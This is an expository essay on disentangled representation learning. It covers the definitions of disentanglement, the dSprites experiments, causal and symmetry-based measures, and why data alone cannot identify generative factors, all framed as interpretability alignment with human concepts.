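# Disentangled Representations and Interpretability as Alignment with Human Concepts

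## Latent variables, concepts and explanations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers. No programmer decides beforehand what these numbers should mean. They result from training, which adjusts the network until its outputs are good enough. Researchers call each number a latent variable, and the whole set that a network uses to encode an input its representation. A representation is disentangled, roughly speaking, when each latent variable responds to at most one property of the world behind the input. It is interpretable when a person can understand what the latent variables stand for. Much research has assumed that disentangling the variables makes them interpretable, but some researchers now argue that this assumption ignores the person who has to understand them.

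*Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013) calls latent variables with no preset human meaning "anonymous". Bengio considered this anonymity a strength because it lets a model pick up structure that nobody knew enough to specify, but someone must then work out what each variable represents.

### One object, a few numbers

Suppose each small picture in a large collection shows a single object on a plain background, and the objects differ only in size, colour, shape and position. An encoder, the part of a network that compresses the input, turns the few thousand pixels of a picture into perhaps ten numbers. A second part, the decoder, is trained to redraw the picture from those numbers alone, so the encoder has to keep the information the decoder needs.

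Size, colour, shape and position are the generative factors here. Generative factors are properties of the world that help cause the observed data. The ten numbers are the latent variables. Nothing makes the third number stand for size, so it could hold size plus a little colour, or half of the position.

An example from Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, shows the appeal of a good encoding. When someone flips the light switch in a room that is being filmed, every pixel of the video changes, although only one thing has happened. In a representation with a variable for "lights on", only that variable changes.

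Researchers have worked with pictures like these for a decade. Each image in the standard collection, dSprites, shows a white shape on a black background. *High-Fidelity Synthesis with Disentangled Representation* (2020) lists what varies: three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations, and 32 positions along each axis. Every combination occurs once, which makes 737,280 images. Colour is constant, but a variant called Color-dSprites varies it. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) describes a physical version, for which researchers mounted printed objects on a robot arm inside a closed black box and took more than a million photographs. They set colour, shape, size, background, camera height and the arm's two joints separately.

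In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) trained an encoder with ten latent variables on the dSprites images, without labels. They added a penalty that pushes the variables to carry little information and to be statistically independent. After training, one variable tracked horizontal position, another vertical position and a third size. Two more tracked rotation, and the remaining five carried almost no information. With the penalty set to zero, the factors were heavily mixed across the variables.

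Even the tidy result does not quite match how a person would describe the pictures. Rotation is one concept, but it took up two latent variables (something like the sine and cosine of the angle), and shape had no variable of its own. Higgins and colleagues remark that agreement with human intuition was very common in their runs but "not guaranteed". Others have found less agreement on the same images. In *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019), a related method separated size and the two positions well but failed on shape and rotation. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) examined a network of the type Higgins and colleagues used, on images in which only size and orientation varied. Only one latent variable was active, and it encoded size but not orientation.

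Results on drawings also don't carry over easily to photographs. The robot-arm researchers trained 270 models on simulated and real versions of the same scenes, and encoders trained on simulated images separated the factors rather poorly in the real ones. The single-object pictures are useful because their causes are fully known, but they are weak evidence about messier data.

### Turning one knob

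How would anyone find out what a given latent variable responds to? The obvious method is to look for correlations, and it can mislead.

Suppose that half the objects in the collection are large, and that 90 percent of the large ones are red but only 10 percent of the small ones are, because whoever assembled the collection drew on two different toy sets. Someone looking through the pictures will find that 90 percent of large objects are red. But if we set the size to large by hand in the program that draws the pictures, and leave everything else to run as before, the object will be red 50 percent of the time, the same as in the collection overall, because changing an object's size does not change its color.

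The second procedure is an intervention, usually defined in a structural causal model, where each variable has a rule that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. Here the toy set affects size and colour, the four factors affect the picture, and the picture affects the latent variables. An intervention, written do(G = g), replaces the rule for the factor G with the fixed value g. It leaves the causes of G unchanged, and the variables downstream of G still follow their usual rules.

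The difference matters when naming latent variables. A variable that responds only to colour will still be correlated with size across this collection, so an analyst who relies on the correlation might label it "size". If she changes the size from small to large while holding the colour fixed, the variable does not change, which shows that the label is wrong.

Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, sort explanations by three questions from Judea Pearl: what if I see, what if I do, and what if I had done? On their account, a network trained on labelled examples can answer only the first. For example, because a rooster crows before sunrise every morning, its crowing is enough to predict the sunrise, but knowing that silencing the rooster would not prevent the sunrise requires a causal model.

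*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes an illustrative case in which a person has a set of knobs, each controlling one generative factor, and a display of the latent variables. She turns only the size knob. If only one variable changes, and she can follow how it changes, she has good reason to label it "size", but if four variables change erratically, no single label will fit.

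Bengio admits that it is not obvious what should count as a factor, and proposes that factors may be the things one could control separately, changing one but not the others. In dSprites the controls are settings in a program, and in the robot box they are motors and printed parts. Ordinary photographs have no such controls. CelebA, a widely used set of 202,599 pictures of celebrities' faces, has labels for 40 attributes, so a researcher can compare faces that differ in an attribute, but she cannot change that attribute in the person photographed.

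### From pixels to concepts

Many methods explain a network's decisions in terms of its input. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. Marconato and colleagues illustrate a limitation of this approach with a picture of a red sports car that a classifier has tagged as "positive". The map highlights the car, but it doesn't show whether the classifier responded to a car, to something red, or to something sporty.

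All three properties occupy the same pixels, so the same highlighted patch is compatible with all three answers, even though they lead to quite different predictions. If the classifier relied on the color red, it will accept a red tractor and reject a silver sports car. If it relied on the presence of a car, it will do the reverse. A user who has only the map cannot tell which to expect, and predicting the classifier's behavior was much of the reason for asking for an explanation.

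A patient user could learn more from many maps. Holmberg and colleagues note that explanations of single images may add up to an understanding of the whole model. That is fair, but the user still has to work out from the highlighted patches that the model relies on colour, and has to come up with the idea of colour herself.

This is why research on explanation has moved towards concepts. A concept-based explanation shows how much "red", "car" and "sporty" each contributed to a prediction. Some methods look for concepts inside a trained network. One widely used technique finds directions in the space of latent variables that correspond to a concept such as "striped", and can also show how strongly a network associates red with fire engines. Other researchers build the network so that it first predicts named concepts and then bases its decision on them. *Human-interpretable model explainability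 on high-dimensional data* (2020) explicitly links explanation to disentangling. It replaces the pixels with separated factors such as lighting and position, then divides the credit for a prediction among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory.

Explanations based on latent variables help only if the variables are labelled correctly. If a variable labelled "colour" also rises with size, a report that "colour" contributed most to a model's output is worse than no report, because the reader will believe it.

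The labels also have to mean something to the reader. Holmberg and colleagues adopt an old definition of explanation, in which someone explains something to someone, and they criticise work on explainable AI for tending to neglect both the explainer and the recipient. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a doctor who may need the notion "intraepithelial" to understand a prediction, while the patient doesn't understand the word. A human concept, then, is a distinction that a particular person can recognise and use, and it usually has a name. Philosophers and psychologists have no agreed theory of what concepts are beyond this. People can have a concept of something while holding false or incomplete beliefs about it, as most of us presumably do about gold.

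### Two observers

If understanding depends on the listener, a theory of interpretable representations has to include the listener, as the model of Marconato and colleagues does. In their model, generative factors G cause an observation X, such as a picture of one object. A machine encodes X in its latent variables M, and a person encodes the same X in her own vocabulary of concepts H, which depends on her background, expertise and goals. Only the concepts in H have names to begin with, and a latent variable gets a name when someone assigns it one of theirs.

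Marconato and colleagues use "alignment" to mean a match between latent variables and human concepts, not between an AI's goals and human values. Whether a latent variable's name keeps its meaning when passed to a person depends on this match.

The model separates the factors, G, from the human concepts, H, even though the two look the same in the single-object pictures. The factors there are size, colour, shape and position, which are also the words anyone would use to describe the pictures. They match because people wrote the drawing program and gave it settings they had words for.

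Two examples from the same paper show that the factors that generate an image can differ from the concepts people use to describe it. A colour-blind person may be unable to distinguish certain wavelengths of light that help cause the image, and so has no concept matching that factor. A ripe apple looks as it does because of biological processes in the tree's reproductive cycle, which most people could not describe. They call the apple "red", which is not one of those processes but which everyone understands, because noticing it has been useful to human beings. Marconato and colleagues conclude that the generative factors may be thoroughly opaque, while a person's own concepts are understandable to her by definition.

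In the robot box, a simpler example, two of the factors are the angles of the arm's joints, one turning about a vertical axis and the other about a horizontal one. A person looking at the photographs would more naturally say that the object is further to the left or higher up. An encoder that recovered the two joint angles exactly would have found the true factors, but the viewer would still have to translate those angles into positions.

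Marconato and colleagues trace the hope that separated factors will be readable to a survey, *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012). The survey's main case for disentangling is practical. Light, shape and material interact in an image, and a shadow can look like an edge, so a representation that keeps these sources apart should be more robust. It is also hard to know in advance which factors a later task will need, so separating as many as possible is safer than discarding some. In an aside, the survey suggests that people may have names for categories because the world's statistics contain such groupings, which brains discovered and culture passed on. If so, a network that finds the same groupings should learn categories close to the ones people name. *Where and What?* (2021) states more directly that the separated factors "should ideally coincide with natural concepts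 summarized by humans".

Whitney thinks latent variables are likely to coincide with human concepts for sights and sounds, where people are very good at working out what produced the data, but he is doubtful about other kinds of data. His example is the stock market. The best single variable for predicting prices might be some blend of public opinion, consumer confidence and the chance of a rise in interest rates. That blend could be a real and independent axis along which the market varies, but an investor would still find three separate variables easier to follow, even though they describe the market's behaviour less well.

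Suppose an encoder has given each generative factor its own latent variable. Is that enough for a particular person to understand the variables, or must they also be related to concepts she already has?

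## What makes a representation disentangled

Researchers have not agreed on what "disentangled" means, and the definition affects whether disentanglement is enough to make variables understandable to a person. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (Liu, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) noted that no definition was yet widely accepted, and *L-VAE* (2025) still mentions several before adopting one. The main definitions mostly agree about simple pictures in which every combination of size, colour and position occurs equally often. They disagree when size and colour are correlated in the data, when an object can rotate in three dimensions, and when one of the factors is a category such as shape.

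In what follows, G₁, …, Gₙ are the individual generative factors and M₁, …, Mₖ the individual latent variables.

### Statistical independence

The simplest definition requires the latent variables to be statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no hint about the values of the others:

p(M₁, …, Mₖ) = p(M₁) × … × p(Mₖ)

Total correlation measures the gap between the two sides of this equation, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Many training methods try to reduce it. *L-VAE* uses a variant in which independent Gaussian (bell-curved) sources generate the data, and each source should end up in its own compact subspace. Total correlation is practical because researchers can estimate it from the latent variables alone, without knowing any of the factors.

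In the earlier collection drawn from two toy sets, half the objects are large, and 90 percent of the large objects and 10 percent of the small ones are red. If an encoder has one variable for size and one for colour (red or not red), those variables are not independent, even though the encoder looks ideal. Large red objects make up 45 percent of the collection, but would make up 25 percent if the variables were independent. The total correlation is about 0.53 bits.

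A worse encoder does better on independence. It keeps the size variable but replaces colour with "typicality", which is 1 if an object has the usual colour for its size (large and red, or small and not red) and 0 otherwise. Ninety percent of large objects and 90 percent of small ones are typical, so size and typicality are exactly independent. Together they also determine the colour, so no information is lost. But typicality is clearly entangled, because a value of 1 means "red" for large objects and "not red" for small ones.

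Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, found the same problem with image collections. They selected subsets of four collections in which the factors had correlations above 0.8, then made entangled copies of the factors by mixing them with random cubic polynomials. If low total correlation were a good sign of disentanglement, the original factors should have scored lower than the mixed copies. They did so in 86 percent of cases on the robot-arm images, but in only 16 percent on dSprites and less than 10 percent on the other two collections.

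### One factor per latent variable

Most definitions therefore mention the factors explicitly. Let g be the process that turns factors into a picture, and f the encoder that turns the picture into latent variables. Following one with the other gives a function from factors straight to latent variables. For two factors, *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) requires this function to have the form

(M₁, M₂) = (m₁(G₁), m₂(G₂))

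where m₁ and m₂ can be any functions at all. Size and colour pass this test whether or not they are correlated. Typicality fails, because it changes when either the size or the colour changes.

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, call this property modularity and distinguish it from two other properties people often want. In a modular representation, each latent variable conveys information about at most one factor. In a compact one, each factor affects only one or a few latent variables. In an explicit one, a simple rule such as a weighted sum recovers the value of each factor.

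The difference between modularity and compactness explains a result from the previous section, where a network used two latent variables for rotation. If the two variables are the sine and cosine of the angle, the representation is modular, since neither variable depends on any other factor, but it is less compact than a single angle would be. Ridgeway and Mozer argue that this is not a defect, because a single number from 0 to 360 would put 359° and 1° far apart, although the pictures look nearly identical, while the sine and cosine keep them close. They add that forcing a network to find the smallest code can leave training stuck on a poor solution. So they define disentanglement by modularity and explicitness and leave out compactness.

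*A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) arrives at the same pair, after showing that several rival definitions describe one product structure in different mathematical settings. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) equates disentanglement with modularity alone. That definition seems too weak. An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every picture is perfectly modular, because its latent variables don't depend on any factor.

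To test what a latent variable depends on, Ridgeway and Mozer use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Ideally, a latent variable has high mutual information with one factor and none with the rest. On the toy sets, this test both reports a false dependence and misses a real one. The colour variable looks impure because it carries 0.53 bits about size, but it does so only because large objects are usually red. Typicality depends on both colour and size, but the test cannot detect this because it compares a variable with one factor at a time. Typicality carries no information about size alone, and none about colour alone, since 90 percent of both red and non-red objects are typical.

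### Fixing one factor and changing the others

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, use interventions to avoid this problem. Their account covers both the factors in the world and the encoder, and it is important to distinguish the two.

Factors are disentangled in the world if none of them causes another. Then setting one leaves the others as they were:

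p(Gᵢ | do(Gⱼ = g)) = p(Gᵢ) for every i ≠ j

The factors can still be correlated if they share a cause. In the toy collection, the shared cause is the toy set, but changing an object's size does not change its colour. Suter and colleagues give the example of a 3D printer that can make certain shapes only in certain colours. Properties do not qualify as separate factors if changing one necessarily changes another. Liu and colleagues point out that removing a heart from a body also removes its ventricles, so "has a heart" and "has ventricles" are entangled in the world, whichever encoder is used.

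An encoder can still mix factors that are separate in the world. To detect this, Suter and colleagues test whether fixing one factor prevents interventions on all the others from changing a latent variable. They call their measure expected maximal post-interventional disagreement (EMPIDA). Suppose a latent variable M equals the size plus a fifth of the colour, where size is 1 for large and 0 for small, and colour is 1 for red and 0 otherwise. The calculation for size goes as follows.

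1. Set the size to large and leave colour alone. Half the objects are red, so M averages 1.1.
2. Keep the size at large and also set the colour to red. Now M is 1.2.
3. Take the distance between the two results, which is 0.1.
4. Repeat with every other setting of the remaining factors and keep the largest distance. Setting the colour to "not red" gives M = 1.0, so the largest distance is still 0.1.
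5. Do all this for each size and average the results, weighting each size by how often it occurs. Small objects also give 0.1, so the answer is 0.1.

In general, writing G₋ᵢ for all the factors except Gᵢ,

EMPIDA(Gᵢ, Mⱼ) = average over gᵢ of max over g₋ᵢ of d[ p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ)), p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ, G₋ᵢ = g₋ᵢ)) ]

where d is a measure of distance. If we fix colour instead and vary size, the answer is 0.5. So M mainly tracks size, but not cleanly. A representation is disentangled if, for every latent variable, there is at least one factor for which EMPIDA is exactly zero.

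The intervention matters in Step 1. If an analyst just selected the large objects in the collection instead of intervening, M would average 1.18, because most of them are red, and her baseline would already reflect the toy sets.

Step 4 uses the worst case rather than the average, and Suter and colleagues have evidence that this matters. They trained five kinds of network on dSprites, with ten latent variables each. One of the fifty variables had a nearly linear relationship with size on average. It ranked in the top third by mutual information and in the top 18 percent by a measure based on prediction, but in the bottom 4 percent for robustness to interventions. Changing the object's position or orientation could shift the variable's value considerably even when the size stayed the same, so someone who used it to estimate size would sometimes be badly wrong.

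Suter and colleagues take d to be the distance between two averages, while Marconato and colleagues allow any measure of difference between probability distributions. The second definition detects an encoder whose average output does not depend on colour but whose output becomes noisier for red objects. Neither definition detects the encoder with constant output, for which every distance is zero, so a variable can be unaffected by the other factors and still carry no information about its own.

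### Every combination has to be possible

A researcher can measure EMPIDA without running new experiments if each picture is labeled with the values of its factors and the factors don't cause one another. The researcher works out the effect of an intervention by reweighting the existing pictures. In dSprites, every combination of factor values occurs exactly once, so the researcher still needs the labels but doesn't have to reweight.

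Wang and Jordan looked for a trace that causal disentanglement leaves in unlabelled data. They consider the support of the variables, meaning the set of values that can occur, however rarely. If the variables do not cause one another, they argue, the support of the whole set should be the full product of the separate supports:

supp(M₁, …, Mₖ) = supp(M₁) × … × supp(Mₖ)

On a scatter plot, two such variables fill a rectangle, even if most points lie near the diagonal. In the toy collection, size and colour are strongly correlated, but all four combinations occur, so the condition holds.

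Wang and Jordan give a small example of how mixing two variables can make the possible values of one depend on the other. Let M₁ range from 1 to 2 and M₂ from 0 to 2, and replace them with their sum and their difference, M₁ − M₂. If the sum is 4, both variables must be 2, so the difference can only be 0. If the sum is 1, the difference can only be 1. Their score, built on this idea, measures how far the actual support is from a filled box. In the test with correlated factors, it picked the unmixed version 98 percent of the time on dSprites, compared with 16 percent for total correlation. On pictures of cars, however, another measure of dependence did better, with 96 percent to their score's 89.

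The argument needs an assumption, usually called positivity, that a shared cause may make some combinations of features rare but does not rule any out. If the toy sets contained no large object that wasn't red, size and colour would fail the test, although neither causes the other. Wang and Jordan mention photographs of animals, where "is a rabbit" excludes "is in the sea". They treat this as one feature affecting the other, but the combination could equally be missing because of where photographers take their pictures.

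Passing the test doesn't prove disentanglement either. Size and typicality pass it, since large and small objects can each be typical or untypical. Wang and Jordan do prove a converse for continuous variables. Under further conditions on how two candidate representations relate to each other, independent support determines the variables up to reordering and separate changes to each one. They revised the theorem after other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version. It doesn't cover on-off variables like typicality.

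### Transformations that do not interfere

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from changes instead of factors. They imagine an object on a grid that can step horizontally or vertically and can also step around a circle of hues. If it walks off one edge of the grid, it reappears at the opposite edge. These changes form what mathematicians call a group, since doing one change after another gives a further change in the group, and every change has a reverse. The group T is also a product,

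T = T₁ × T₂ × T₃

where T₁ contains the horizontal steps, T₂ the vertical steps and T₃ the changes of hue. Each kind of step leaves the other two properties alone, and the order of the steps makes no difference.

Let f be the whole path from a state of the world, w, through the picture to the representation. The representation is disentangled with respect to this product if it satisfies three conditions. Every change t in the world must have a counterpart that acts on the representation. Changing the world and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it and then applying the counterpart, so that f(t · w) = t · f(w). And the representation must divide into parts, one for each component of the group, such that each component moves only its own part. With two components this means

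(t₁, t₂) · (b₁, b₂) = (t₁ · b₁, t₂ · b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the two parts.

One encoding that works puts each property on a circle. On a grid N squares wide, a horizontal position x becomes the pair (cos(2πx/N), sin(2πx/N)), and a step to the right rotates that pair by one Nth of a full circle. The vertical position and the hue have their own pairs, which this step leaves unchanged. This encoding uses six latent variables for three properties, which the definition permits because a part can have any number of dimensions. So Higgins and colleagues, like Ridgeway and Mozer, do not require compactness. The network they trained on pictures of such a grid learned a rougher encoding with one latent variable per property. The variables changed with position and hue, but along straight lines, so they did not represent the wrapping around at the edges.

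Nothing here depends on how often anything occurs, so it does not matter that size and colour are correlated in the toy collection, as long as each can change separately.

### Recovering the true factors

A last definition compares what a network has learned with the right answer. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, suppose that a true decoder f draws each picture from its factors, and that a trained network has its own decoder f̂ which can draw exactly the same pictures. They then define the entanglement map

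v = f⁻¹ ∘ f̂

The learned decoder turns values of the latent variables into a picture, and that picture has particular values of the true factors. A graph records which latent variables affect which factors. The learned representation is completely disentangled if this graph matches latent variables and factors one to one. The network has then recovered the true factors, though possibly in a different order and on different scales.

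The change of scale can be highly non-linear, as *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes, so long as it is smooth and has a smooth inverse. For example, a network might learn the logarithm of size. But it can't scramble the sizes, because a smooth, invertible function of one number must always increase or always decrease. Modularity has no such restriction. Recovery also excludes the encoder with constant output and pairs each factor with a single latent variable, so it is much stricter than the other definitions.

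Complete recovery is often unrealistic. Lachapelle and colleagues describe a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, where the factors are the three horizontal positions. If the tree's position gets its own latent variable, while the robot and the ball share two variables that each depend on both of their positions, they call the result partial disentanglement. The term covers every graph between a one-to-one pairing of factors with variables and one in which every factor affects every variable, so it is not very informative unless the graph is specified. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) uses a narrower notion, in which several factors may share one component of the representation but no factor may be split across components.

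Marconato and colleagues define a related property, content-style separation, in terms of EMPIDA. It requires that one group of latent variables not change when the style, such as the background, changes but the content stays fixed. The content factors can be mixed in any way within that group, and the remaining latent variables may also contain content.

Correlated factors are harder to handle here than for modularity. Lachapelle and colleagues assume that the factors are independent given the past and another observed quantity, such as an action or the source of the data. Size and colour would satisfy this assumption if the pictures were labelled with the toy set each object belonged to, but not otherwise.

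### Turning in three dimensions

Pilots describe an aeroplane's orientation with three angles: heading, pitch and roll. A program that draws aeroplanes could take each angle as a separate setting, and we might naturally want one latent variable per angle.

Under Higgins and colleagues' definition, a disentangled representation can separate an object's orientation from its colour, but it must keep orientation in one part rather than split it into rotations about three axes. Turning an object by 90° about one axis and then by 90° about another leaves it in a different orientation from the same two turns in the opposite order. In a product of groups, the order of changes from different components can't matter, so the group of three-dimensional rotations is not a product of rotations about three axes.

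Defining disentanglement as statistical independence leads to the opposite conclusion. If every orientation is equally likely, heading, pitch and roll are independent of one another, so latent variables equal to the three angles satisfy the definition.

The causal definition seems to treat the three angles as independent, because the program can set each one without changing the others. But an encoder receives only the picture. When the nose points straight up, changing the heading and changing the roll produce the same set of poses, so the picture doesn't show which of the two changed. A latent variable that follows the heading in other poses will therefore respond to the roll in this one. EMPIDA measures the worst case, so this pose alone is enough to spoil the result, but the three angles can pass if the program never draws it. I suspect few people would want the answer to depend on whether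 the program draws one particular pose, and the symmetry definition has the advantage of explaining the problem.

Lachapelle and colleagues assume that a factor can be any real number and that different values always give different pictures. Their definition of recovery therefore does not apply even to a flat picture that turns in its own plane, because 0° and 360° give the same picture.

### Shape

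The three shapes in dSprites are a square, an ellipse and a heart. They have no natural order and nothing lies between them.

This does not prevent a representation from being modular. An encoder could use a single latent variable with the values 1, 2 and 3, one for each shape. That is modular and compact, but it is not explicit, because no single cut-off separates the ellipse at 2 from the shapes at 1 and 3. Three yes-or-no variables, one per shape, are modular and explicit but less compact. Compactness and explicitness therefore conflict when the factor is a category.

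The causal definition can also handle a category such as shape, since the program can switch from a heart to a square. But this switch can change the encoder's orientation variable even when the orientation is fixed. A square looks the same after a 90° turn, so any encoder must give it the same latent values at 0° and 90°. A heart looks different after the turn. If the orientation variable distinguishes the two angles for hearts, it must change for at least one of those angles when a heart becomes a square. Strict disentanglement therefore fails on the collection researchers built to study it, unless the encoder discards information about which way the hearts point.

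Shape fits the symmetry definition least well. For Higgins and colleagues, a symmetry leaves an object's identity unchanged, so no transformation in their example turns a heart into a square. Shape therefore gets no part of the representation, and the definition doesn't specify where information about it should go. An encoder could add a constant to the horizontal position variable whenever the object is a heart and still satisfy the definition, because the variable would still move in step with the object. One could add shape swaps to the group of symmetries, but that would be a formal convenience more than a description of anything that happens to objects.

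Lachapelle and colleagues restrict their theory to continuous factors, which leaves a choice among three shapes outside it.

### Who supplies the factors

Typicality looks like an obvious mistake only because size and colour were on the list of factors from the start. A different drawing program could choose the size by coin toss, separately make the object typical with a probability of 90 percent, and then work out the colour from those two choices. It would produce the same pictures in the same proportions as the toy sets did. For this program, size and typicality are the factors, and colour is an entangled mixture of the two.

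Under every definition that mentions factors, the verdict reverses accordingly. Modularity is judged by whether a latent variable depends on one of the listed Gᵢ. EMPIDA is computed by fixing and changing the listed Gᵢ, and Suter and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations usually assume these factors are known. The causal condition on the world does exclude typicality in the original toy collection, because setting every object to large would cut the share of typical objects from 90 to 50 percent. But working that out requires knowing how the pictures were produced. Lachapelle and colleagues say openly that a mathematical definition rests on the existence of a true decoder, which captures the natural factors.

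The choice of which factors to list also matters in practice. Suter and colleagues compared five kinds of network, and one ranked first for robustness to interventions but last on the measure based on prediction. They attributed the low ranking partly to the fact that its designers had not counted shape as a factor when they tuned it.

Higgins and colleagues replace the list of factors with a way of splitting the group, which raises the same issue. The moves on their grid can count as two components, horizontal and vertical, or as a single component called position, and a representation can be disentangled under one split and entangled under the other. A ring of six squares can be split further, into whether the square's number is odd or even and its remainder when divided by three. (Their own example is a ring of four, which does not actually split.) The toy collection also has a split that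 includes typicality. If the two basic changes are "switch the colour" and "switch the size and the colour together", the first alters typicality but not size and the second alters size but not typicality, so size and typicality form a disentangled representation.

Some definitions don't need a list of outside factors. One is statistical independence, but it favours typicality over colour. Many other representations also satisfy it equally well, which is the starting point for a proof that data alone cannot determine which representation is disentangled. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018) instead calls a representation disentangled if changing one module, or group of latent variables, always yields another valid picture. This definition doesn't need the list either, but someone still has to divide the latent variables into modules.

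Higgins and colleagues assume that the world splits naturally into separate properties, such as position and colour, and they treat finding this split as a different problem from defining disentanglement. They suggest that an agent could discover the split by acting. For instance, an agent that drops things might learn to separate vertical movement from horizontal. They leave how to do this for future work.

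## Why data alone do not determine the factors

If nobody supplies a list of factors, a network has only the pictures to learn from. However many pictures there are, they do not reveal the factors that produced them unless the researcher adds an assumption about how the factors behave or how they turn into pictures.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call a model identifiable if any two versions of it that produce the same distribution of data are identical, including in their latent variables. In practice, researchers accept a slightly weaker definition that ignores harmless differences, such as the order of the latent variables or the scale of each one.

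### Two coin tosses

Let A be 1 if an object is large and 0 if it is small, and let B be 1 if it is red and 0 if it is not. Two separate tosses of a fair coin determine A and B. A third bit, A xor B, is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1.

| A (large) | B (red) | A xor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely, so A and B are independent fair bits. The first and third columns also contain each combination exactly once, so A and A xor B are independent fair bits too, as are B and A xor B. Either of these other pairs keeps all the information in A and B, because any two of the three bits determine the third.

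A xor B is the "typicality" of the previous section with 0 and 1 swapped. In that section, a test of independence favoured typicality over colour, but here all three pairs pass it perfectly. As before, a drawing program that tossed coins for size and A xor B would produce the same pictures in the same proportions as one that tossed coins for size and colour. No statistic computed from the pictures can therefore show which program ran, however many pictures are collected.

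### Two Gaussians

With continuous factors there are infinitely many rival pairs. Let x and y be independent standard Gaussians, meaning bell-curved variables with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and define

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

The joint density of x and y is (1/2π) exp(−(x² + y²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Since u² + v² = x² + y², the new variables u and v have the same joint density, so they are also independent standard Gaussians. The same is true for a rotation by any angle, not just 45°, because a scatter plot of x and y is a round cloud that looks the same from every direction.

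This matters because many disentangling methods assume latent variables of this kind. A variational autoencoder, the type of network that Higgins and colleagues trained on dSprites, usually pushes its latent variables towards independent standard Gaussians. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that one could rotate those variables and add a first step to the decoder that rotates them back. The decoder would then produce the same images with the same probabilities, but each latent variable would represent something different.

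Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis, which explains data as weighted sums of hidden factors. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) recount in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, the problem can be solved for linear models if the factors are not Gaussian. To see why, suppose x and y are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that they fill a square. Turning the square by 45° gives a diamond, in which the range of v depends on u, as in Wang and Jordan's example of sums and differences. Requiring independence therefore picks out the original axes. This is the basis of linear independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers the factors, up to order and scale, if the data are weighted sums of independent factors and at most one of them is Gaussian.

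The pixel values in a picture are not weighted sums of an object's size and position. For example, doubling the object's distance from the left edge doesn't double the brightness of any pixel.

### When the mixing can take any form

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the function from factors to data can take any form, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they explained how to build whole families of them. Their construction, which a longer paper of 1999 also covers, starts with any two continuous observed variables, x₁ and x₂. For each case, find where x₂ ranks among all cases that share the same value of x₁:

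g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every such group, so g is independent of x₁. Together, x₁ and the rank determine x₂. But x₁ could have been anything, such as the brightness of the top-left pixel. That pixel would then count as one of the recovered factors if independence were the only criterion.

The result became widely known in research on disentanglement through Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors with a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(G) has exactly the same distribution as G, although almost everywhere each output of f depends on every one of the factors. The proof reduces the general case to the Gaussian one:

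1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value that a standard Gaussian has at that percentile.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussians, so that each new variable mixes all the old ones.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1, which returns the variables to their original scales.

An object at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for horizontal position has values of 0.99 and 0 after step 2, and the 45° mixture above turns these into 0.70 and 0.70. Both new variables are therefore at the 76th percentile. If the object shrinks to the median size without moving, both fall to the 50th. The new variables are as evenly spread and as independent as size and position, but each depends on both factors.

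Suppose a method that uses only pictures finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to G. If the factors were f(G) instead, the method would receive the same pictures, but its representation would be completely entangled. The method therefore can't produce a disentangled representation in both cases.

The theorem rules out success on arbitrary data without an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the task may still be possible in practice. A decoder for f(G) has to undo all four steps before it can produce any output, so a training method that favours simple decoders might well avoid that decoder. But this preference is an assumption, and it gives the right answer only if the true process is simple in the same sense. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and continuous. Locatello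 and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors, and the coin tosses show that binary factors have the same problem.

### What the built-in preferences achieved

Some networks did separate size from position without labels, so their built-in biases evidently suited dSprites to some extent. Locatello and colleagues tested how reliably this happened. They used six recently proposed methods, each of which adds a different penalty to a variational autoencoder. They trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds (which fix the network's starting weights, among other things), on seven collections of small images. This produced more than 12,000 networks, which they scored with six measures of disentanglement.

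The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 percent. A network with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

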